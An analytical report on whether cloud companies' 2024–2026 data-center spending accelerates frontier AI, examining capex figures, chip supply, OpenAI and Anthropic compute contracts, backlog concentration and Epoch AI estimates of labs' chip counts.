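# Does the Cloud Companies' Data-Center Buildout Speed Up Frontier AI?

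## The question and the buildout

Hyperscalers, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, are the companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale and rent out the computing power. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they have spent fast-growing sums on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). They rent much of the new capacity to frontier labs, the developers whose models are among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known of these customers. Google rents capacity to labs and also owns one, Google DeepMind.

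The hyperscalers describe themselves as suppliers open to every customer, but a supplier can still speed up a technology that its customers develop. The question is whether the best AI systems would be less capable today if these four companies had built less, and if so, by how much.

Measuring how much the buildout speeds up frontier AI requires a unit. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models from different years. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from Epoch AI, the research group that built the index, shows the best score rising by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out. At that rate, if less building had left today's best score 3.5 points lower, the buildout would have brought the frontier forward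 by about three months.

The effect of having "built less" also depends on how many companies cut back, since one company's spending may make little difference while the combined spending of all four makes a large one. If Oracle alone had stayed out, other cloud companies would probably have bought its chips and rented them to the labs. If all four had held their budgets at 2023 levels, chipmakers would have sold far fewer chips, and it is hard to name another buyer with that much money.

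For the buildout to speed up frontier AI through the seller's customers, five things have to hold:

1. The spending becomes working computing capacity, or compute.
2. Frontier labs get a good part of that compute.
3. The labs use it to develop models, and not only to serve users.
4. More compute for research makes the models more capable.
5. The labs could not have got equivalent compute elsewhere.

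A weak link anywhere weakens the claim, and the weaknesses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the hyperscalers add 100 units of compute, and frontier labs rent 40 of them and use 20 for research. If the labs would have found 10 of those 20 elsewhere anyway, only 10 units of the buildout could have advanced the frontier, even though no link failed outright. This calculation omits an indirect route, in which compute that only serves users earns revenue that later pays for research.

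Faster progress is different from a more intense race, which usually means that the leading labs are close together and each feels pressed to release its next model soon. If the leading lab got all the new compute, the frontier would advance faster, but rivals would fall behind and the leader might feel less hurried. If the fourth-place lab got it and caught up, the best available model would be no better, but four labs would now be close together, each with a reason to cut its testing short. The counterfactual question is about the frontier, so evidence of more intense competition does not answer it.

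### How a lab makes and serves a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. To develop a new model, researchers first train many small ones, most of which are never released. These differ in some respect, such as network design or the mix of training data, and the researchers keep the changes that still help as the models get bigger.

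The next step is pretraining. The model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This takes about six arithmetic operations, called FLOPs, per parameter for each token. The total is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

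After pretraining, the lab trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program. Software or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. One task can take many attempts, so much of the compute at this stage goes into running the model rather than updating it.

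Running a trained model is called inference. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what pretraining takes, but the computation is repeated for every user request. Labs also use inference in research, to produce the attempts in reinforcement learning, to write training data and, more and more, to write their own code. An outsider cannot tell from the hardware whether a chip running inference is serving a paying customer or helping to build the next model, which makes the third link hard to check.

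Nearly all of this happens in large data centers because of the amount of computation involved. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 40,000 years, and 200,000 of them would need about ten weeks if they could work together. Making them work together is difficult because each chip handles only a slice of the model or of the data, and the chips have to combine their results after every step. They need very fast connections and, for the most part, short distances between them, along with as much electricity as a city uses. A single user's request needs only one or a few machines, and a company can spread that work over many sites.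 The size of the single site matters for training, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Some labs build their own data centers, as SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, did with Colossus 2, but a fast-growing lab may not be able to pay for one when construction has to start. Amazon built a site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. When it was the largest in the world, Epoch AI estimated it at $35 billion in capital costs, 1.1 gigawatts of power and roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of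 2026. A company growing that fast can pay rent out of this year's revenue and investment, but it could hardly have paid for the building two years earlier. The hyperscaler has the credit, land, grid connections and long relationship with the chipmakers, as well as other customers if the lab fails.

AI labs also rent computing capacity from companies other than the hyperscalers. Anthropic, for example, now uses Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site. Where one lab rents from a rival, the fifth link is weaker than one would expect from the hyperscalers' size.

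### What the companies are spending

Companies report this spending as capital expenditure, or capex, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects what Amazon, Google and Microsoft told investors in late October 2026. The table adds Oracle, with capex derived from its cash-flow figures.

| Company | Capex, 2026 | Latest quarter | On 2027 |
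|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | $78.7 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | to "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | $45.2 billion | growth in the fiscal year to June 2027 (said in July) |
| Oracle | about $56 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026 | about $28 billion (June to August) | no capex forecast in its September release |

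Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $23 billion and free cash flow of minus $5 billion for the quarter to August. The difference is what it spent on equipment and buildings. For the fiscal year before that quarter, it reported $32.0 billion and minus $23.7 billion, and the difference is the $56 billion.

Together the four come to over $640 billion a year, and the rise has been steep. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's capex was $128 billion in 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, began 2026 with a forecast of $175–185 billion, already more than double its 2025 spending (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

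Most published totals for capital spending, including the widely quoted $720–740 billion for "big tech", include Meta, which plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026. Meta builds mostly for its own products and models, so any effect on AI progress does not come from a seller speeding up its customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects hyperscaler capital spending of $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, but Epoch AI also normally counts Meta as a hyperscaler.

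Capex is a rough measure of the compute on offer, and it can overstate or understate it. Some of the money buys other things, such as the robots and satellites included in Amazon's total. When Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, it cited the higher cost of memory, according to Fortune (2026), so the extra 10% bought the same machines at a higher price. Some of Google's spending also goes to compute for its own use. Its chief financial officer said in February that most of the money would go to compute for Google DeepMind and to meeting demand from cloud customers, but did not say how much would go to each.

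Capex also excludes capacity that a company leases or that somebody else pays for. In July, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast to $175 billion without changing what it planned to build. Microsoft (2026) explained on its earnings call that it had lengthened the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, which under accounting rules moves some future leases into a category that does not count as capex. (The further cut to $170 billion in October was due to late deliveries from outside suppliers.) Oracle's customers have prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under large AI contracts, and the chips they supplied are in Oracle's data centers but not in its capex. Differences of ten or twenty billion dollars between companies therefore mean little, but the overall growth is too large for accounting to explain.

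Where the money comes from matters for the fifth link. For years the hyperscalers could pay for data centers out of the profits of their other businesses, which no lab could match. That is now only partly true. Amazon (2026) took in $168.3 billion of operating cash over twelve months but ended up $42.4 billion short after its investments. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Oracle sold $20 billion of stock. Only Microsoft says it expects to stay cash-positive through its fiscal year. Investors would probably have given the labs or smaller cloud companies some of the outside money that now pays for the buildout. It seems less likely that they would have lent as much, as cheaply, to companies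 without Amazon's or Alphabet's earnings behind the debt.

### From money to working chips

Chip sales give the best available estimate of how much computing capacity all this spending has bought. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. The total stock of AI chips, as distinct from new sales, had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By Epoch AI's later count, world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta together held about 71% of world capacity at the end of 2025.

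Some of that growth would have come without bigger budgets, because chips improve. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 1.7 a year from higher spending. Over two years, quarterly sales of compute grow about 6.3-fold with budgets rising as they have, and would grow about 2.2-fold with flat budgets. By this crude estimate, two years of rising budgets made the new compute coming onto the market nearly three times what it would otherwise have been.

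The real difference could be larger, since big orders help pay for the design of better chips, and chips might have improved more slowly without those orders. But the figure is too high as an estimate of what the four sellers did, because the sales figures also include Meta, smaller cloud companies and Chinese buyers. Still, it suggests that the effect at the first link is a factor of two or three in new compute, not ten.

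The companies' delivery figures support the first link more directly. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity in the quarter to June and expects roughly to double its total in two years. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts in its latest quarter and has delivered more than 300,000 AI chips since the end of May. None of the sellers reports much idle capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. With capacity this short, a lab that lost one supplier would struggle to replace it quickly, which supports the fifth link, at least over a year or two.

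A company starts spending on a data center long before its chips are running. It first secures land and a power connection, then puts up the building, and finally installs and tests the chips, which are the most expensive part. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that chips have relatively short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases if demand weakened. Microsoft has also nearly halved the time it takes to put chips into use after they arrive at its largest sites. Other commitments extend much further ahead. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of them, some lasting past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

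Plans also slip. In October Microsoft disclosed that some capacity it had expected from outside providers was late. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026), one such provider, IREN, moved a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027. IREN attributed the delay to a customer's design change and supplier scheduling.

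Once the chips are running, a lab still needs months of experiments and training before it can release a model. The record budgets of 2026 therefore contributed little to the models of late 2026, which were developed in data centers whose construction began in 2024 or earlier, even if some of the chips inside were new. If the current spending does speed up frontier AI, most of the effect will appear in 2027 and 2028, so comparing this year's capex with this year's models would miss it.

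## What the cloud companies say and what they have signed

The hyperscalers each claim to be open to every customer, but in different ways. Adam Selipsky, then head of Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), told customers in November 2023 that they needed a real choice of model developers. His warning about relying on one developer was easy to understand because OpenAI's board had just dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that its cloud, Azure, would host the Grok models of xAI, which competes with Microsoft's partner OpenAI. Two months later Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke to investors about Google's new contract with OpenAI, its main rival in chatbots, and called Google Cloud "an open platform".

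Oracle applies the idea to chips as well. Its chairman, Larry Ellison, announced a policy of "chip neutrality" in December 2025, after Oracle sold its share of the chip designer Ampere. In an October 2026 keynote, Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, discussed working with OpenAI and other technology companies and offering more kinds of AI chip, according to Kang's Korean-language *Oracle Expands Cooperation with OpenAI* (2026). One addition is the TPU, Google's AI chip, according to Cloud Watch's Japanese-language report on *Oracle AI World 2026* (2026).

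Selipsky and Nadella were talking mainly to businesses that want to use models. A cloud company can list thousands of models in its catalogue because each one takes up only as many chips as its users need. Developing a frontier model takes a large block of chips, which very few customers can pay for. A long catalogue is therefore weak evidence about who gets those blocks.

### Neutral in what sense

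A cloud company could call itself neutral because it sells to any lab, because it has no stake in which lab wins, or because its sales don't change how fast the field advances. The executives' statements mostly amount to saying that their companies sell to any lab.

That claim is fairly well supported. OpenAI now has contracts with all four companies, since Microsoft loosened its exclusive role, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google also sells TPU systems outright. According to Fitzgerald, Google told investors in October 2026 that building up inventory for those sales had reduced its cash flow.

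But a supplier that is short of chips still has to decide who gets them first. In its S-1, the prospectus that a company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". It adds that they could learn about its plans from what it orders. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes both warnings. This part of a prospectus lists everything that might go wrong, so the warnings do not show that any supplier has done either.

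Three of the four companies clearly do have a stake in which labs succeed.

| Seller | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% in October 2025 | up to $5 billion, agreed November 2025 | MAI |
| Amazon | up to $50 billion, agreed February 2026 | $18 billion invested | Nova |
| Google | none disclosed | 14% in early 2025, and an option on $10 billion of shares | Gemini |
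| Oracle | none disclosed | none disclosed | none at the frontier |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the figures for Amazon's investment in Anthropic and for Google's option. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a dated list of Anthropic's deals, gives Microsoft's commitment to the company. Later funding rounds have probably diluted the two percentages.

Amazon once reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mostly on its Anthropic stock, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. When Anthropic first filed to go public in June 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, Fortune named Amazon and Google as the early investors with the most to gain. The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models for it. According to EconoTimes, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

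Microsoft and Amazon each hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives them little reason to favor one customer over the other, but a strong reason to want both to grow and a financial interest in better frontier models. Oracle has no comparable shareholding, but it depends on the orders OpenAI has placed with it.

The effect of renting out chips on frontier AI is hardest to judge at Google, because its Gemini models compete directly with those of its largest customers. Amazon's Nova and Microsoft's MAI models have not been at the frontier. Google still allocates about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although that half includes serving Gemini to business customers. Some of the chips Google rents to Anthropic would otherwise have gone to Google DeepMind. Renting them out moves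 research from one frontier lab to another, which speeds up frontier AI only if Anthropic uses the chips better than DeepMind would have. Oracle has no lab of its own, so a chip it rents to OpenAI is more likely to be a net gain for frontier research.

Selling to every lab on equal terms, or owning no shares in any of them, would not make a cloud company neutral about the pace of frontier AI. A company that doubled every lab's compute on equal terms would be treating the labs fairly and might speed them all up. Moving chips from one lab to an equally good one would be unfair, but it might not change the pace at all.

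### Stargate and OpenAI's contracts

Headline figures combine money that a lab must pay, capacity that it may take up later and plans with no signed contract. Stargate, the best-known project in the buildout, began mostly as a plan. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025 as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, including $100 billion immediately.

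The joint venture itself made little progress. By September 2025, according to CryptoRank, OpenAI was using the Stargate name for all its data-center projects, including its contract with Oracle. No company ever owed another the $500 billion, and adding it to the contracts under that name would count the same data centers twice.

The partners' first site was in Abilene, Texas. In September 2025 they named five more: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio and one in the Midwest. They put the total at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion. On November 20, 2026, almost two years after the White House announcement, Oracle described Abilene as nearly complete. Shackelford had all its permits, and Oracle expected the handover of Nvidia's newest server racks there within weeks.

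The contract behind these two sites is the largest in the industry, but its exact size is hard to establish. On June 30, 2025, Oracle disclosed a contract worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 fiscal year (which begins in June 2027), without naming the customer. investingLive's *OpenAI confirmed as Oracle's US$30bn cloud client, fueling stock surge* (2025) reports that Altman confirmed the partnership three weeks later, but not the amount. In the quarter to August 2025, Oracle added $317 billion of contracted revenue. TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract* gives the commonly cited figure of $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts. Over the contract's term of about five years, that averages $60 billion a year, about twice the rate Oracle first disclosed.

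capefearadvisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, searched Oracle's filings and both companies' statements for the $300 billion figure and found it in none of them. Oracle's annual report attributes its growth in contracted revenue to "certain significant cloud contracts" and names no customer. The estimate is still a reasonable one, given the jump in Oracle's accounts and the joint announcements. As late as November 2026, Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, described the contract as $300 billion over five years.

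Oracle used its November statement mainly to say that it had secured all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract and that any report to the contrary would be wrong. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle posted the statement a minute after US stock markets closed and did not mention which reports it meant. Part of the money came from a $20 billion sale of debt and shares earlier that month. The funding may well be complete, but Oracle's plan for raising it had changed since June, when the company told investors that it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026.

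When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft. The companies did not publish how long the contract runs or how much computing capacity it covers. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter from July to September 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI would take a little over six years to spend $250 billion.

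Microsoft and OpenAI depend heavily on each other. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that found about 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI. Close to half of the $34 billion in costs on an OpenAI income statement went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors.

OpenAI signed its first contract with Amazon in November 2025, for $38 billion of Nvidia chip use over seven years. On February 27, 2026, the two companies added $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, a chip Amazon designs. As part of that agreement, Amazon was to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due at the start and the rest dependent on conditions. The investment was one of a set of funding agreements that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, according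 to The Information's *Oracle* page.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's contracts are easier to examine because the company is going public. Its amended S-1 of November 2, 2026 lists the minimum it owes each cloud company, along with dates and conditions for cancelling. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms, and the table combines them with the terms of OpenAI's contracts.

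| Lab and seller | Value | Term | Capacity | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oracle | about $300 billion, by press reports | about five years | 4.5 gigawatts | Abilene nearly complete; Shackelford awaiting racks |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | not published | not published | $10 billion paid, July–September 2026 |
| OpenAI, Amazon | $38 billion plus $100 billion | seven years; eight years | about 2 gigawatts of Trainium in the larger deal | expanded in February 2026 |
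| Anthropic, Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | several gigawatts of TPUs | amended through October 2026 |
| Anthropic, Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | target of 1 gigawatt of Trainium running in 2026 | in force; only a serious breach by Amazon allows cancellation |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | delivered in stages | began in November 2026 |

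These three minimums are larger than the sums the companies first announced, although announcements usually sound bigger than the contracts behind them. Anthropic's commitment to Azure was $30 billion in November 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and has since grown by half. In mid-2026, inter.capital listed Anthropic's Amazon contract at "100+" billion dollars. The April 2026 TPU agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom had no published price.

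Anthropic also expects to take more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125–150 billion, but leaves this out of its table of obligations, so the amount counts as a plan until more detail appears. Forlini's total of $542–567 billion, from the first public version of the S-1, includes the TPU estimate. The newest amendment, dated November 10, puts purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030.

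The three clouds' minimums make up only about 31% of the obligations that Anthropic listed on November 2. This suggests that Anthropic can get a great deal of compute without the three clouds, which matters for the fifth link. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029. Anthropic has also started a program called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases capacity from partners that provide the land, power and buildings. It owes $125.2 billion in rent under these leases.

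The 31% understates Anthropic's dependence on the cloud companies for two reasons. First, Anthropic Direct still draws on their money. Forlini lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, along with $42 billion from Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs. Second, the alternatives to the clouds come later. Sean spreads each minimum evenly over its contract and gets roughly $34 billion a year for the three clouds. The November 10 filing lists $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, so the clouds' share of near-term payments is probably closer to half. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them, but most of that change will come after 2027.

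### What a minimum payment does

Ordinary cloud customers pay for what they use, but Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon contain a "true-up" clause. If the seller has provided the capacity, Anthropic must pay an agreed minimum even if it uses less. For example, if the minimum for some period is $10 billion and Anthropic uses $7 billion worth of computing, it still owes the other $3 billion.

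The payments still depend on delivery. A minimum payment protects the seller if the customer changes its mind, but not if the seller itself is late. Under its contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can cancel any stage of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, and some of the capacity Microsoft rents from others is running late.

Other contracts are much looser. One of the SpaceX agreements could bring in up to $45 billion, according to inter.capital, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is sure to pay only about three months' rent. Unlike a $44.9 billion minimum, such a contract would not help a builder borrow for a data center that takes two years to construct.

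This is how a lab's contract can cause construction, as well as reserve capacity that a cloud company would have built anyway. The seller uses the minimum payment the lab has committed to as support for borrowing and for ordering land, power equipment and chips, even if the lab doesn't have the cash yet. Anthropic can cover the coming year's payments because it held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its ability to pay after that depends on growth. The amount due within twelve months slightly exceeds its annualized third-quarter revenue, and its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

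Fixed payments also encourage a lab to use spare chips for research. It has to pay for the chips even if its users don't need them, so it gives up little by running more experiments or a longer training run. If demand for Claude, Anthropic's model, fell by a fifth next year, a lab that paid by use could cut its bill, but one with large minimums would have a reason to shift the spare chips to research. No document shows a lab doing this, and a lab could try to sublet the capacity instead. Still, fixed payments give labs an incentive to speed up development when commercial demand disappoints, whereas one would expect development to slow if customers alone decided how much compute the labs used.

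Some of Oracle's customers commit even earlier. In its 2026 fiscal year, Oracle received $4.6 billion in customer payments made so far ahead of delivery that accounting rules treat part of them as loans to Oracle. It had received no such payments in the previous two years, according to capefearadvisors. When customers prepay for the chips or supply their own, Oracle mainly contributes a powered building and the staff to run it. Those are scarce, but the customer had already found the money for the chips, so less of the resulting compute counts as capacity Oracle added.

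### How much of the backlog belongs to two labs

Companies report signed but unearned revenue as remaining performance obligations, or backlog. If a lab signs a firm five-year contract for $50 billion, the seller adds $50 billion to its backlog at once and moves it into revenue as it delivers the computing. The seller leaves out options and hoped-for orders until the customer commits to them. Backlog is therefore a better guide to binding commitments than announcements are, but the revenue still depends on the seller being able to deliver and the customer being able to pay.

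Oracle's backlog was $664 billion at the end of August 2026, $209 billion more than a year earlier, and the OpenAI contract made up almost half of the total, according to *Oracle's stock moves higher on surging cloud infrastructure revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026). Oracle has been trying to spread the risk across more customers. Its executives attributed the backlog's growth in the quarter that ended in November 2025 to contracts with Meta, Nvidia and others, according to the transcript *Q2 2026 Oracle Corp Earnings Call*. No customer supplied as much as 10% of Oracle's revenue in any of the past three fiscal years, but OpenAI's large payments have yet to begin.

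Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of its $625 billion backlog. The total has since reached $677 billion, up 73% in a year, as Scott reports in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog*. If OpenAI has kept paying about $10 billion a quarter and has signed nothing new, its share would now be around $250 billion, or 37%. Anthropic's minimum commitment would add another 7%.

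AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion is 19% of that. OpenAI's two contracts total $138 billion, which would be 24% of the backlog if nearly all of that amount were still outstanding. Google's cloud backlog was a little over $460 billion in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's current minimum would be about a quarter of that, though the backlog has probably changed since.

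Together, OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly $950 billion to $1 trillion of a combined backlog of about $2.4 trillion, or about two-fifths. The dates do not match exactly and two of the OpenAI amounts are estimates, so the true share could plausibly be between a third and a half. Even a third would be a remarkable share for two customers and strong evidence for the second link.

The labs' share of the backlog overstates their share of this year's computing, partly because long contracts count for more in a backlog than in any one year's data centers. Anthropic's Amazon contract averages $11 billion a year over ten years. OpenAI's Oracle contract is less than three times as large in total, but it averages more than five times as much per year because it runs for only five years. Business customers also often sign for short periods or pay as they go, which keeps much of their use out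 of the backlog.

The concentration also limits what the sellers could do if they wanted to slow down. Oracle could not withdraw from frontier AI without breaking a contract that makes up nearly half of its future business. It might be able to replace the customer. *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk* reports that Oracle's managers say they can move AI capacity between clients within hours and have over 700 AI customers. That is believable for a few thousand standard servers. Finding another tenant for 4.5 gigawatts would be much harder, and the few companies that could afford it are mostly other frontier developers.

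### Investments that come back as revenue

Some of the money that labs pay cloud companies came from those companies. Under its February agreement with OpenAI, Amazon buys new OpenAI shares for $15 billion. Over the following years, OpenAI pays AWS for computing, and AWS records the payments as revenue. Amazon gets the money it spent on shares back as sales, but it has to build and run the data centers. In effect, it trades some computing for part of OpenAI. If the shares rise in value, Amazon reports a further profit.

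Critics call this "circular funding", as Fortune noted in February 2026, and worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is. How far the worry applies depends on the size of the investment relative to the contract:

- Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI, if it pays the full amount, equals 36% of OpenAI's two AWS contracts.
- Amazon's $18 billion in Anthropic equals about 16% of Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS.
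- Microsoft's $5 billion in Anthropic equals at most 11% of the Azure minimum.

So even in the most circular of the three cases, most of the money has to come from somewhere else. For Anthropic, it increasingly comes from customers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, well above its compute bill. Outside investors have also put in large sums, including $30 billion in a February 2026 round led by the Singaporean fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue.

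The circularity matters less for the pace of AI than for Amazon's share price. A chip that OpenAI rents with Amazon's money supports the same research as one it rents with subscribers' money. The effect on research depends on whether the lab could have raised the money elsewhere. In 2023, Anthropic's annual compute bill was under half a billion dollars, so a few billion dollars from Amazon or Google could multiply the compute it could rent, and few other investors were offering as much. By late 2026, the same sum would cover a few weeks of its bill. The sellers' investments probably made their largest difference to frontier research before the record spending began.

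### Reserved for research or for users

Contracts specify a sum, a period and sometimes a number of gigawatts or a type of chip. The published terms do not divide the capacity between developing models and serving users, and the companies usually mention both together. Oracle attributes its growth to demand for "AI Cloud Training and Inferencing Services". Anthropic tells investors that it needs compute to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models", but does not give the proportions.

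The S-1 is more informative about intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The filing carries more weight than a keynote because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. But it is also meant to sell shares, and investors in late 2026 like to hear about AI that improves itself. At the least, Anthropic has told the people who will finance its contracts that model development is central to its business.

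Oracle's November statement draws the most direct connection between a cloud company's construction and a frontier model. Oracle wrote that OpenAI trained "Astra-6", evidently GPT-6 Astra, at Abilene. The first three links are therefore on the record for this site: Oracle's spending produced a working campus, a frontier lab got the use of it, and the lab trained a leading model there. Oracle had a strong incentive to mention a famous model in a post meant to calm investors, but OpenAI could easily have contradicted the claim.

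The statement doesn't indicate how many of Abilene's chips OpenAI used for the training, for how long, or whether OpenAI could have trained the model on time in one of Microsoft's data centers. The day after a training run ends, the same racks can serve the model to users under the same contract and at the same price.

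## Who uses the chips and for what

Oracle's statement about Abilene covers one campus and one model. To judge the whole buildout, we also need to know what share of the world's AI chips frontier labs use, and what share of those chips go to developing models. No lab publishes a full count of its chips, and the cloud companies do not report how many each customer has. The best estimates come from Epoch AI, which bases them on power figures, bills and satellite images. By its figures, the five largest American labs together were probably using less than half of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. OpenAI, the largest of the five, used about half of its chips for research.

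### Counting a lab's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts the chips that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI can each use, whoever owns them. Because chips differ in speed, the totals are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

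OpenAI's chips are the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed how much power its computers can draw, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from the power, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as everyone else. If Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each in a given period, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. Epoch would then attribute 60 of every 100 megawatts that OpenAI added in that period to H100s.

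Several inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Newer chips compute more per watt, so the answer depends on how long they took to get from Nvidia into a working data center. Epoch AI puts this delay at between half a quarter and two quarters. It also puts a 10% chance on the 1.9 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The model therefore repeats the calculation many times with different values for each input. The estimate is the middle result, 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 90% of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

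The estimate from power can be checked against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the year-end rate of spending by the rental prices of the time, which gives 1.64 million. The two calculations share few inputs, so their agreement makes the estimate more credible. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from power is 384,000 and the estimate from spending is 506,000.

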